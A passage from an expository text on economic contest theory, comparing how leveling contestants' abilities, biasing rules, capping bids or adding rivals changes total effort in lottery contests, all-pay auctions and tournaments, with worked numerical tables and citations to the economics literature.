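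If the average unit cost stays fixed and all three contestants remain active, total effort doesn't change. Unit costs of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 produce 55.6 units of effort, the same as 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2. But if the costs spread out to 0.4, 1.2 and 2, the last contestant drops out, that contestant's cost no longer counts in the sum, and the other two produce 62.5 units. Once someone has dropped out, widening the gap further in this way raises total effort.

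### What a designer would choose

An organizer who can't make anyone more able may still be able to bias the rules. The usual way to model this is to multiply each contestant's output by a weight before calculating the shares. If a judge counts the laggard's output double, for example, the laggard's weight is 2. The rules are neutral if all the weights are equal.

Franke and colleagues study a politician who wants as much lobbying as possible, measured by output, and can give some lobbyists more weight than others. In their example, four lobbyists have unit costs of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the fourth stays out under neutral rules. The weights that maximize output bring the fourth lobbyist in by counting each unit of that lobbyist's output about 2.6 times as much as a unit of the first's. The next table scales the example up to a prize of 100 and adds total spending and a third set of rules, which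 equalizes the lobbyists' chances of winning.

| Rules | Chances of winning | Total output | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60%, 20%, 20%, 0% | 40 | 56 |
| Output-maximizing | 39%, 28%, 28%, 6% | 45.1 | 69.1 |
| Equal chances | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 42.2 | 75 |

*Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2013), the published version, states the general results. The best rules encourage weak contestants and never exclude strong ones. With only two contestants, they equalize the chances of winning, but with more, they do so only if the contestants are identical. If at least three contestants are available, at least three take part, though very weak ones may still stay out. For example, if the fourth lobbyist's unit cost is 6 instead of 4, including that lobbyist is no longer worthwhile, and the best total is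 45.

Weights do not change the formula for spending, $Vp_i(1-p_i)$, so the designer's problem comes down to choosing the chances. The total of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is highest when all the chances are equal, which is why equal chances maximize spending in the table. Output is spending divided by unit cost, so a designer who wants output prefers to get the spending from able contestants. The best chances are those for which

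$$\frac{1-2p_i}{c_i}$$

is the same for every active contestant. If it were higher for one than for another, shifting a little of the chance of winning toward the first would raise total output. With two contestants, the condition holds only at 50–50. With three or more, it gives abler contestants a higher chance, though always less than half.

The third contestant is worth including because a contestant with about a 50 percent chance of winning barely changes their spending when that chance shifts slightly. Two contestants with equal chances spend 25 each. If the designer moves one percentage point of the chance of winning from one of them to a third contestant, the one who lost the point still spends 24.99 and the third spends 0.99.

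Franke and colleagues tentatively suggest that, if lobbying is wasteful, formal procedures such as public hearings may reduce it by making it harder for politicians to favor weak lobbyists. In the example, returning to neutral rules would reduce spending from 69.1 to 56.

### When the best rules favor the strong

Fu and Wu (2020) show in *On the optimal design of biased contests* that a designer who wants to maximize total effort should sometimes favor strong contestants. They point out that the usual argument for leveling depends on having only two contestants. With three, favoring one also changes how the other two compete with each other.

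In one example, ten contestants value the prize differently, from 2.9 for the strongest down to 2.0 for the weakest. Each pays 1 per unit of effort, so effort equals spending. When decisiveness $r$ is 1 or less, contestant $i$'s effort is $r\,p_i(1-p_i)v_i$, where $p_i$ is their chance of winning and $v_i$ is how much they value the prize. For any given set of chances, lowering $r$ reduces everyone's effort by the same proportion, so the chances that maximize total effort do not depend on $r$. In this example, those chances range from 16.7 percent for the strongest contestant to 1.7 percent for the weakest.

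The weights that produce those chances do depend on $r$. In the lottery contest, where $r = 1$, neutral rules would give the strongest contestant a 23.6 percent chance and keep the three weakest out. That is more unequal than the designer wants, so the best rules favor the weak, and the weakest contestant's weight is 1.23 times the strongest's. At $r = 0.4$, a lead in output improves a contestant's chance much less. Neutral rules would give the strongest contestant about an 11 percent chance and the weakest about 9 percent. This is too equal, so the best rules favor the strong, and the strongest contestant's weight is 3.6 times the weakest's. At $r = 0.9$, the contestant who ranks seventh gets the highest weight.

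Leveling is not always optimal, but in this example the best weights raise total effort by only about 2 percent compared with neutral rules, both at $r = 1$ and at $r = 0.4$. Fu and Wu also mention real policies that favor the strong, such as government support for "national champions" in industry. These policies show that people bias rules toward the strong, but not that doing so raises total effort.

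Maximizing total effort can even require giving the weakest contestant a better chance of winning than the strongest. Fu and Wu construct a case with the same ten contestants in which the strongest should win 9.2 percent of the time and the weakest 11 percent. This result requires an unusual relationship between effort and output, under which a better chance of winning motivates the strong less than the weak. They also find that if the designer cares only about the winner's effort, as a company might when it promotes one manager and loses the others, the best rules keep only the two strongest contestants active and let the stronger of them win more often.

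Some of the results hold even when every contestant has a different cost curve and a different way of turning effort into output. In this setting, Fu and Wu (2020) find in their *Supplement to “On the optimal design of biased contests”* that a designer who wants to maximize total effort should still keep at least three contestants active if possible and should not let anyone's chance of winning exceed one half.

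### Biased rules and changed abilities

Weighting a contestant's output can have the same effect on the chances of winning and on spending as changing the contestant's ability, but a different effect on output, because a weight doesn't change the cost of producing each unit. With unit costs of 1 and 4, giving the laggard a weight of 4 makes the match even and raises total spending to 50, or 25 each, just as cutting the laggard's unit cost to 1 would. With the weight, however, the laggard still pays 4 per unit and produces only 6.25 units, so total output is 31.25, compared with 50 if the unit cost were cut.

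In the contest with unit costs of 1, 1.2 and 1.4, output rises from 55.6 to 58.8 if the second contestant becomes as able as the first, but falls to 54.8 if the second contestant instead gets a weight of 1.2. The chances and the spending are the same in both cases. Output falls with the weight because the third contestant cuts back just as much, while the second is no more productive than before.

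Multiplying every contestant's weight by the same number has no effect on output, whereas making every contestant more able raises it. Weights also have to be set by someone, and in a war or a race between companies there may be nobody who can decide that one side's output counts double, although either side may become more able. The best weights for a designer are therefore poor evidence about what happens when a laggard improves.

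A head start works differently from both. In a lottery contest with neutral rules, if contestant $i$ has a head start of $h_i$ and still chooses to produce something, their output satisfies

$$x_i+h_i = \frac{V\,p_i(1-p_i)}{c_i}$$

For a given chance of winning, each unit of head start replaces one unit that the contestant would otherwise have produced. Fu and Wu use this kind of substitution to prove that a designer who wants more effort never needs head starts. Any head start can be replaced with a weight that gives the contestant the same chance of winning and makes them work harder.

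## Checking how decisively effort picks the winner

In a lottery contest, a contestant with twice the rival's output wins two times out of three. Many contests are more decisive. A sprinter who is slightly faster on the day wins the race, and the first laboratory to file gets the patent. Others, such as an essay prize with a hasty judge, leave more to luck. How much leveling can raise total effort depends heavily on decisiveness, written $r$ in Tullock contests.

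### Two contestants at any decisiveness

With decisiveness $r$, the first contestant's chance of winning is

$$p_1 = \frac{x_1^r}{x_1^r+x_2^r}$$

One more unit of output raises this chance by $r\,p_1p_2/x_1$, and the same steps as in the lottery then give what each contestant spends:

$$c_1x_1 = c_2x_2 = rV p_1p_2$$

The two again spend the same amount, so their outputs are in inverse proportion to their unit costs. Let the first contestant be the leader, and write $\omega$ for $c_1/c_2$, the laggard's ability as a fraction of the leader's. Then

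$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\omega^r}, \qquad S = \frac{2rV\omega^r}{(1+\omega^r)^2}$$

A higher $r$ raises spending by making each additional unit of output count for more, but it also lowers spending by making the chances of winning more unequal, which shrinks $p_1p_2$. When the contestants are equally able, only the first effect operates, so total spending is $rV/2$.

These formulas hold only as long as the laggard would rather compete than stay out. The laggard's expected profit is $Vp_2(1-rp_1)$, which turns negative once $rp_1$ exceeds 1. Substituting for $p_1$ gives the condition

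$$r \le 1+\omega^r$$

The limit is 2 for equally able contestants and about 1.19 when the unit costs are 1 and 4. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, brings together several economists' results on what happens on either side of it. Up to the limit there is a single equilibrium, and it is pure, meaning that each contestant chooses one definite output. Between the limit and $r=2$, the leader still does so, but the laggard competes only some of the time. Expected total spending in this range is

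$$S = \frac{2V\omega\,(r-1)^{1-1/r}}{r}$$

With unit costs of 1 and 4 and $r=1.5$, for example, the laggard competes about 40 percent of the time, and expected total spending is 26.5. Above $r=2$, expected spending and the chances of winning are the same as in an all-pay auction.

### Solving the all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction the higher output wins for certain, so no pair of fixed outputs is stable. If the outputs differ, the loser is spending money for nothing and should stop. The winner could then cut back to almost nothing, and the loser would want to overtake. If the outputs are equal, either contestant could turn a coin toss into a certain win with a tiny increase. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both contestants choose their output at random. This can describe a real contest even if nobody deliberately randomizes, as long as neither side can predict what the other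 will do.

Arye Hillman and John Riley solved this contest in 1989, in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*. Take the prize of 100 and the unit costs of 1 and 4 again. The laggard never produces more than 25 units, because 25 units cost as much as the prize is worth. The leader can therefore win for certain by producing just over 25, and keep about 75. Every output that the leader might choose in equilibrium has to be worth the same 75, or the leader would drop the worse ones. If $F_2(x)$ is the probability that the laggard produces no more than $x$, then

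$$100\,F_2(x) - x = 75, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F_2(x) = 0.75 + \frac{x}{100}$$

The laggard has no way to guarantee a profit and only breaks even. Writing $F_1(x)$ for the same probability for the leader,

$$100\,F_1(x) - 4x = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F_1(x) = \frac{x}{25}$$

The leader is equally likely to produce any amount between 0 and 25. The laggard produces nothing three quarters of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to produce any amount in that range. On average, the leader produces 12.5 units and the laggard about 3.1, and each spends 12.5. The leader wins 87.5 percent of the time.

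In general, expected total spending is $\omega V$, which is 25 here. Two equally able contestants together spend 100 on average, the entire prize, though their total in any single contest can be anywhere from 0 to 200.

### How much leveling adds

In the next table, the prize stays at 100 and the leader's unit cost at 1, while the laggard's unit cost falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1. The second column illustrates what each value of $r$ means.

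| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with twice the rival's output | Total spending, laggard's unit cost 4 | Unit cost 2 | Unit cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 22.2 | 24.3 | 25 |
| 1 (lottery) | 67% | 32 | 44.4 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 26.5 | 52.9 | 75 |
| 2 | 80% | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| All-pay auction | 100% | 25 | 50 | 100 |

Full leveling raises total spending by less than 3 at $r=0.5$, by 18 in the lottery and by 75 in the all-pay auction. It matters most where small leads decide the outcome. When luck plays a large part, the laggard already has a fair chance and the leader already has to worry about losing, so there is little discouragement to remove. Output follows the same pattern, rising from 13.9 to 25 at $r=0.5$, from 20 to 50 in the lottery and from 15.6 to 100 in the all-pay auction.

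The gains also come at different points as the laggard catches up. In the lottery, most of the increase comes while the laggard is still well behind. In the all-pay auction, cutting the laggard's unit cost from 4 to 2 adds 25, and cutting it from 2 to 1 adds another 50. Helping a laggard catch up only halfway therefore has only a modest effect in a very decisive contest.

Expected spending can equal that of an all-pay auction even when the contest is not perfectly decisive. It already does at $r=2$, where a contestant with twice the rival's output still loses one time in five.

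With a large gap, a less decisive contest can attract more spending. When the laggard's unit cost is 4, spending peaks at about 32.3, where $r$ is roughly 1.1, and then falls to 25. Sahm proves that total effort always rises and then falls when the contestants are unequal, and that the peak comes at a lower $r$ when the gap is wider. If the laggard's unit cost is 9, the peak is at about 0.7. (Sahm's contestants differ in how much they value the prize, but the result carries over to unit costs.) Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, credit the economist Hanming Fang with the simplest such comparison, which is that the lottery draws more effort than the all-pay auction if one contestant is more than $1+\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4, times as strong as the other.

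An organizer who can't level a lopsided contest may therefore be able to get more effort by leaving more to chance. Sahm mentions rules that can change how decisive effort is, such as the number of jurors in a trial, technical limits in car racing and the size of the ball in table tennis. Leaving more to chance makes the result less reliable, since the leader wins 80 percent of the time in the lottery and 87.5 percent in the all-pay auction. For someone who regards the spending as waste, the all-pay auction is better here because contestants spend less and the leader wins more often, but only while the gap stays wide. If the laggard catches up, the all-pay auction becomes the most wasteful contest in the table.

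### Removing the strongest contestant

A wide gap between contestants can depress effort so much in an all-pay auction that the organizer might do better without the leader. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) call this the exclusion principle in *Rigging the lobbying process*. A politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may gain by excluding those who value the political prize most.

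Suppose that three lobbyists value a prize at 100, 50 and 49, and that each pays 1 per unit, so output and spending are the same thing. Economists call this amount a bid. Only the two strongest lobbyists bid anything. If their values are $v_1$ and $v_2$, expected total bids are

$$\frac{v_2(v_1+v_2)}{2v_1}$$

which comes to 37.5. If the politician excludes the first lobbyist, the other two are almost equal, and the same formula gives 49 × 99 / 100, or about 48.5. The first lobbyist was contributing 25 on average, but was also scaring off the third altogether and the second half the time.

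The exclusion principle depends on the rule that the highest bid wins. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, propose requiring the strongest bidder to beat every other bid by some margin. They show that the strongest bidder then adds exactly that margin to every bid, while the others bid as before. In the example, a margin just under 50 raises expected total bids to almost 87.5, far more than exclusion does. Weighting the bids also works. If the politician counts the second lobbyist's bids double, the top two are evenly matched and bid a total of 75 on average. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* finds more generally that the exclusion principle becomes obsolete once an organizer can choose the best weights.

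Gale and Stegeman's margin amounts to a head start for everyone but the leader. In noisier contests, contestants use head starts to save effort. But in the all-pay auction the weaker bidders don't cut back, because the leader raises bids by their full head start, which leaves the weaker bidders' odds unchanged. Fu and Wu (2021), in *On the Optimal Design of All-Pay Auctions*, show that the right combination of weights and head starts can eliminate the contestants' expected profit, however unequal the contestants are.

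Fang (2002) proves in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* that the exclusion principle does not apply to the lottery contest. If three lobbyists value the prize at 100, 50 and 49, all of them are active in a lottery, and they bid 39.7 in total. Without the lobbyist who values it at 100, the total drops to 24.7. Each contestant's chance of winning falls as the total bid rises, so when an active contestant leaves, the others' chances can add up to 1 only if the total bid is lower.

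But that argument is about output. When contestants differ in unit cost, removing the leader can raise spending, even in a lottery. With a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1, 4 and 4, total spending is 37. Removing the leader raises it to 50, although output falls from 22.2 to 12.5.

### Capping bids

Capping bids is a gentler way to restrain the strong. The cap applies to everyone, but the strongest bidder is the one who most wants to exceed it. Che and Gale show in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that capping each bid in an all-pay auction between two lobbyists can raise the sum of their bids.

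Without a cap, a lobbyist who values winning at 100 can always shut out a rival who values it at 50 by bidding 50. Now suppose that nobody may bid more than 24. Bidding 24 guarantees the weaker lobbyist at least a tie, which is worth 25, so the weaker lobbyist bids the maximum. The stronger lobbyist does the same. Total bids rise from an average of 37.5 to 48, and the stronger lobbyist's chance of winning falls from 75 percent to 50 percent.

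Only a cap between 18.75 and 25 raises expected total bids. A cap between 25 and 50 leaves them at 37.5, and one below 18.75 lowers them. Che and Gale note that real spending on American congressional elections doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited campaign contributions. They don't treat this as proof, because much else changed in those years and donors had ways around the limits.

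The result also depends on how the politician breaks ties. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, finds that a cap can at most double total bids if each side wins half the ties. Breaking ties slightly in favor of the weaker side, with a somewhat higher cap, can quadruple them. If the stronger side wins every tie, a cap lowers total bids; for the lobbyists with values of 100 and 50, a cap of 25 reduces the total from 37.5 to 21.9.

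Szech's result is also relevant when the leader's advantage is a lower unit cost. Under a common spending limit, the leader can still produce more than the laggard for the same money, which has the same effect as winning every tie. If nobody may spend more than 50 in the all-pay auction with unit costs of 1 and 4, the laggard can produce at most 12.5 units. The leader needs only slightly more than that to win, and expected total spending falls from 25 to 12.5. A spending cap is much better at leveling differences in wealth than differences in efficiency.

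Noise removes the perverse effect of a cap. Fang shows that a cap can't raise total bids in a lottery contest. With values of 100 and 50, the lobbyists in a lottery bid 22.2 and 11.1. If the cap is 15, the stronger one cuts back by 7.2, but the weaker one adds only 1.3. The stronger lobbyist wasn't certain to win even without the cap, so the weaker one has much less reason to respond than in an all-pay contest. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, extend this to noisy contests with more contestants, where total bids are highest with no cap. According to *Bid caps in large contests*, rigid caps also lower total bids in all-pay contests with many contestants and many prizes if each unit costs the same as the last. They may raise total bids if each unit costs more than the last.

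### Tournaments decided by effort plus luck

Tullock's formula is only one way to describe luck. In a Lazear–Rosen tournament, where each result is effort plus luck, suppose that ability adds to the result too, so that the leader starts out ahead by a gap $d$, and that both contestants have the same costs. As in the contests that Bastani and colleagues study, extra effort matters only when it breaks a tie, and a tie now happens when the laggard is luckier by exactly $d$. Both contestants therefore choose the same effort $e$, given by

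$$V\,g(d) = c'(e)$$

Here $g(d)$ measures how likely a difference in luck of $d$ is, and $c'(e)$ is the cost of a little more effort. If small differences in luck are more likely than large ones, a wider gap makes ties rarer and lowers effort. Drugov and Ryvkin point out that this holds whenever each contestant's luck is drawn independently from the same single-peaked distribution.

For example, let the prize be 1, let an effort of $e$ cost $e^2/2$, and let the difference in luck follow a normal distribution. A smaller standard deviation makes the tournament more decisive.

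| Standard deviation of the difference in luck | Each contestant's effort, gap of 1 | Each contestant's effort, no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The pattern matches the one in Tullock contests. Leveling raises effort by about an eighth in the noisiest tournament and more than sevenfold in the most decisive one. With a gap of 1, effort is highest at an intermediate amount of luck, where the standard deviation equals the gap.

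With other kinds of luck, narrowing the gap between contestants does not always raise effort. If all differences in luck within some range are equally likely, a gap inside that range has no effect on effort. If each contestant performs either one point better than usual or one point worse, a leader who is two points ahead can still end up in a close finish, when the leader has a bad day and the laggard a good one, but a leader who is one point ahead seldom does. Narrowing the gap from two points to one therefore lowers effort, although closing it completely raises effort to its highest level. Complete leveling cannot lower effort in this model if both contestants draw their luck independently from the same distribution, because no difference in luck is then more likely than a difference of zero.

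A gap in ability can raise effort above its level in an even match if the contestants' luck is linked. For example, two equally good lawyers have little reason to prepare if their case goes at random to one of two judges, each strongly biased toward a different side, because the choice of judge will settle the case. If one lawyer is better by about as much as the judges are biased, the case will be close whenever it goes to the judge who favors the weaker lawyer, so both have a reason to prepare.

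## Comparing a closed gap with an added rival

A contest between a leader and a laggard can become more competitive because the laggard catches up or because someone new joins. The newcomer may be as weak as the laggard, as strong as the leader, or somewhere in between. To compare these changes, suppose the leader's unit cost is 1, the laggard's is $c$, and the prize is 100.

### Spending in the lottery contest

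If the laggard catches up completely, the two contestants are equal and spend 50 between them, whatever $c$ was before.

If a second laggard joins instead, the unit costs are 1, $c$ and $c$. Total output is then $200/(1+2c)$, so each laggard wins with a chance of $1/(1+2c)$ and the leader wins the rest of the time. Putting these chances into the formula for dissipation gives total spending of

$$S = 100\,\frac{8c-2}{(1+2c)^2}$$

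If the newcomer is a peer of the leader, the unit costs are 1, 1 and $c$. As long as $c$ is below 2, all three contestants are active and spend

$$S = 100\,\frac{2c(4-c)}{(2+c)^2}$$

When $c$ is 2 or more, the two leaders' output keeps the laggard out. That leaves two equal contestants, who spend 50.

| Laggard's unit cost | No change | Gap closed | Second laggard joins | New peer joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
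| 1.5 | 48 | 50 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 50 | 44.9 | 50 |
| 4 | 32 | 50 | 37.0 | 50 |

Closing the gap adds only 2 to total spending when the laggard's unit cost is 1.5, because such a small gap reduces spending very little. It adds 18 when the unit cost is 4. Adding a second laggard instead raises total spending by 14.5 at a unit cost of 1.5, but by only 5 at a unit cost of 4.

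The second laggard adds so little at a unit cost of 4 because the two laggards mostly compete with each other. The second laggard spends 9.9, but the first cuts back from 16 to 9.9, and the leader spends 1.3 more. At a unit cost of 1.5, the second laggard spends 18.8 and the first cuts back by only 5.3, so most of the second laggard's spending adds to the total.

A second laggard raises spending by more than a new peer does whenever $c$ is between 1 and 2.5. At a unit cost of 2, for example, a new peer drives out the laggard and leaves two active contestants, while all three stay active if the newcomer is a second laggard.

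### Thresholds for spending

Closing the gap brings the effective number of contestants to exactly 2. It therefore raises spending by more than a second laggard would if the effective number with the second laggard is below 2. Setting the formula for the second laggard equal to 50 gives

$$4c^2-12c+5=0$$

The solutions are 2.5 and 0.5, and only 2.5 describes a laggard. With $c=2.5$, the leader wins two thirds of the time and each laggard one sixth. The squares of these chances add up to one half, so dissipation is 50 percent, which confirms the solution. Closing the gap therefore beats adding one equally weak rival when the laggard's unit cost is more than 2.5 times the leader's.

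More than one newcomer might join. With $k$ laggards in all, total spending is

$$S = 100\,\frac{k+(2c-1)k^2}{(1+ck)^2}$$

This rises with every additional laggard, but never reaches

$$100\,\frac{2c-1}{c^2}$$

*Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) derives the same limit to show that dissipation can stay low even in a very large contest. Laggards stop adding output once total output reaches $100/c$, so they cannot push the leader's chance of winning below $1-1/c$. A large contest uses up almost the whole prize only if many contestants are of the most able type.

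The limit equals 50 when $c^2-4c+2=0$, which gives $c=2+\sqrt2$, or about 3.41. Above that cost, closing the gap raises spending by more than adding any number of equally weak newcomers. If the laggard's unit cost is 4, spending stays below 43.75 however many join. Between 2.5 and 3.41, adding enough newcomers raises spending by more than closing the gap, but the number required grows quickly with the cost. At a unit cost of 3, three newcomers bring spending to 49.7 and a fourth brings it to 50.8. At 3.4, it takes 120 newcomers to exceed 50.

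Someone who doesn't know the unit costs can use the leader's chance of winning instead. In a lottery between two contestants, that chance is 71 percent when the unit costs are 1 and 2.5, and 77 percent when they are 1 and 3.41. So if the leader wins less than 71 percent of the time, adding one laggard would raise spending by more than closing the gap would. If the leader wins more than 77 percent of the time, closing the gap would raise spending at least as much as adding any number of laggards.

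### Thresholds for output

Closing the gap looks better if the goal is output, because a laggard gets less output for the same money.

| Laggard's unit cost | No change | Gap closed | Second laggard joins | New peer joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 57.1 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 28.6 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 22.2 | 50 |

With a second laggard, total output is $200/(1+2c)$, which is less than the 50 from closing the gap when $c$ is above 1.5. With any number of laggards, total output stays below $100/c$, so adding laggards can't match closing the gap when $c$ is 2 or more.

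When the laggard's unit cost is between 1.5 and 2.5, adding a second laggard leads to more spending but less output than closing the gap. At a unit cost of 2, for example, a second laggard brings spending to 56 and output to 40, while closing the gap brings both to 50. A government that regards lobbying as waste should therefore worry more about the second laggard. A research sponsor who wants results should prefer to help the existing laggard catch up.

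### When catching up is equivalent to entry

In both tables, closing the gap and adding a second leader have the same effect once the laggard's unit cost is 2 or more. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) notes that a lottery contest always has at least two active contestants, so a laggard facing one leader never drops out. But a second leader can make the laggard drop out, which leaves two equals competing, just as if the laggard had caught up.

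Both changes lower the leader's expected profit by the same amount, but the laggard's profit rises if it catches up and falls to zero if a peer joins.

The same equivalence holds in larger contests. If there are $n$ equal leaders with a unit cost of 1, they produce $100(n-1)/n$ units and keep out any laggard whose unit cost is at least $n/(n-1)$. If such a laggard catches up completely, there are $n+1$ equal contestants. If a new peer joins instead, there are also $n+1$ equal contestants, and the laggard still produces nothing. Either way, dissipation rises from $1-1/n$ to $1-1/(n+1)$, a gain of

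$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

With a prize of 100, spending rises by 16.7 when the number of leaders goes from two to three, by 3.3 when it goes from five to six, and by 0.9 when it goes from ten to eleven. When there are already many leaders, closing a gap or adding a rival has little effect on spending.

Closing the gap and adding a rival have different effects when the laggard is close enough to the leaders to stay active. Suppose two leaders and a laggard with a unit cost of 1.2 together spend 65.6. If the laggard catches up, spending rises only to 66.7. Adding a third leader instead would raise it to 73.5, because the laggard would still take part. In a lottery contest with equal leaders and one laggard, adding another leader always raises spending by at least as much as it would rise if the laggard caught up fully.

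### Partial catch-up and newcomers in between

A laggard may catch up only partway. If its unit cost falls from 4 to 2, total spending rises from 32 to 44.4 and total output from 20 to 33.3. No number of additional laggards with a unit cost of 4 would raise either total as much. Adding one such laggard has the same effect on spending as lowering the existing laggard's unit cost to about 3.07, and the same effect on output as lowering it to 3.5.

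Partial catch-up raises spending much less if the laggard starts out closer to the leader. Cutting the laggard's unit cost from 2 to 1.5 raises spending by 3.6, and even complete catch-up would raise it by only 5.6. Adding a second laggard with a unit cost of 2 would raise it by 11.6.

A newcomer may also be better than the laggard but worse than the leader. Suppose someone with a unit cost of 2 joins a contest where the unit costs are 1 and 4. The leader and the newcomer together produce 33.3 units, which is enough to keep the laggard out, and total spending is 44.4. Spending would be the same if the laggard had instead cut its unit cost to 2. More generally, a newcomer with unit cost $d$ has the same effect as a laggard who improves to $d$, provided that the laggard's original unit cost is at least $1+d$.

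None of these newcomers is better than the leader. A much better one can leave total spending unchanged, because overtaking the leader by a wide margin opens a new gap. If someone with a unit cost of 0.25 joins the contest with unit costs of 1 and 4, the original laggard drops out and the old leader becomes the new laggard, with a unit cost four times the newcomer's, the same ratio as before. Total spending stays at 32, although output rises from 20 to 80. The result is the same if, instead of a newcomer joining, the original laggard's unit cost falls to 0.25.

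### The comparison in an all-pay auction

The comparison is more lopsided in an all-pay auction, where closing the gap raises expected total spending from $100/c$ to 100.

Adding more laggards does not change total spending. However many laggards there are, the leader can still win for certain by producing just over $100/c$ units, and keep about $100-100/c$. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) prove in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that in every equilibrium the leader's expected profit is exactly $100-100/c$ and the laggards expect to break even. Total spending is the prize minus everyone's profits, so it stays at $100/c$.

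Adding a rival can even reduce expected output. With several equal laggards there are infinitely many equilibria, which differ in how often each laggard competes. With unit costs of 1, 4 and 4, the newcomer stays out in one equilibrium, and expected output remains 15.6. If the two laggards behave alike, expected output is 15.2, because the leader produces a little less and the laggards' extra output doesn't fully make up for it. Expected output never falls below about 14.7, however many laggards join.

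These results assume that everyone values the prize equally. In an example from Baye and colleagues, several companies lobby for the right to run a public utility as a monopoly, and a consumer group lobbies against them. The consumer group has more at stake than any single company, since a monopoly would cost consumers more than it earned for its owner. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the consumer group and 50 to each company. Total lobbying spending averages 37.5 with one company and 36.2 with two companies that behave alike, so adding a weak rival slightly lowers spending in this example.

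By contrast, adding a rival as strong as the leader raises spending to 100, just as full catch-up does. Baye and colleagues show that two equal leaders keep out anyone even slightly weaker, so the equivalence requires no minimum gap here. Two equal leaders already use up the whole prize on average, so further leveling or entry leaves spending at 100.

The same logic applies when the laggard only partly catches up. Cutting the laggard's unit cost from 4 to 2 doubles expected spending, and so would adding a newcomer with a unit cost of 2. Expected spending depends only on how the second-best contestant compares with the best, whether the second-best is the improved laggard or the newcomer.

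Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, extends this to contestants whose costs follow different curves. He defines a contestant's reach as the highest output it could produce without losing money if it were sure to win. With one prize, a newcomer whose reach is below the second-highest existing reach doesn't change anyone's expected profit. In one of his examples, a third firm joins two others lobbying for a monopoly. It can gain a little influence very cheaply, but gaining much is expensive. It lobbies and sometimes wins, but total spending stays the same because the other two cut back.

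However, if the third firm's initial advantage is so large that the others can't profitably match it, nobody spends anything, and the third firm wins with the influence it already has. Adding such a rival can therefore eliminate spending rather than increase it.

### Assumptions behind the comparison

The calculations hold the prize fixed, but its size may depend on the number of contestants. If the laggard's unit cost is 1.5, adding a second laggard brings lottery spending to 62.5, compared with 50 for a closed gap. Spending is proportional to the prize, so that advantage disappears if the newcomer's arrival shrinks the prize by 20 percent. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, point out that the prize isn't fixed when AI laboratories tune model architectures, because a laboratory's earnings depend on how good its result is, and more than one can profit.

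They nevertheless use a fixed prize in their own model to isolate the effect of competition. Each contestant pays for one random attempt after another and decides when to stop, and the best result wins. If the number of attempts is unlimited, identical contestants together spend the entire prize on average, whether there are two or ten. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per attempt, two contestants each make 50 attempts on average, and four each make 25. Adding an identical contestant therefore doesn't change average total spending, as in an all-pay auction with two equal leaders, but each contestant is willing to stop at a less exceptional result.

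The calculations also assume that each unit of output costs as much as the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the dissipation for $N$ identical contestants in a lottery contest where an output of $x$ costs $x^\gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}$$

With quadratic costs, $\gamma$ is 2 and every total is half as large as with constant unit costs. Two equal contestants therefore spend 25 in total, and adding a third raises the total to 33.3. The paper notes that a lottery with such costs is equivalent to a Tullock contest with constant unit costs and a decisiveness of $1/\gamma$. Quadratic costs therefore have the same effect as making the outcome depend more on luck, which favors adding a rival over leveling abilities.

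For example, suppose both contestants have quadratic costs and any given output costs the laggard four times as much as it costs the leader. Their total spending is 22.2. Closing the gap raises it to 25, adding a second laggard raises it to 30, and adding a peer of the leader raises it to 31. Closing the gap is no longer equivalent to adding a peer, because with quadratic costs the laggard never drops out. Closing the gap raises spending more than adding a second laggard does only if the laggard's costs are more than ten times the leader's. Adding enough laggards always raises spending more than closing the gap, because total spending approaches 50 as their number grows.

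Closing the gap thus raises total effort more than adding one laggard when the cost ratio exceeds 10 at a decisiveness of 0.5, when it exceeds 2.5 in the lottery, and when there is any gap in the all-pay auction. It is therefore worth finding out how decisive the contest is before comparing the two changes.

Joining a contest and catching up were both free in these examples. Cornes and Hartley count entry costs as part of total spending, which can change the totals considerably. In a lottery with unit costs of 1 and 4, a new peer expects a profit of 25 and would pay up to that much to enter, which could bring the total to 75. The laggard's profit would rise from 4 to 25 if it caught up, so it would pay up to 21 to do so, for a total of up to 71. A second laggard expects a profit of only 1.2, so even a small entry cost would keep it out. Many weak newcomers are therefore unlikely to join unless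 entry costs almost nothing.

Another assumption is that everyone chooses output at the same time. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) studies identical contestants who may see earlier contestants' output before choosing their own. With a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, three contestants who move simultaneously produce 66.7 units in total. Adding a fourth would raise this to 75, but having the original three move one after another would raise it more, to 78.9, because early movers produce more to discourage later ones.

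Finally, the contestants in this comparison know each other's abilities. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, by contrast study all-pay contests in which abilities are private and an organizer can admit only the most able applicants. With a single prize and many applicants, admitting only the best two produces more total effort than admitting everyone. A contestant who is admitted learns that the remaining rival is also strong, so a smaller field can make the competition feel closer.

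## Checking whether the contest is a race over time

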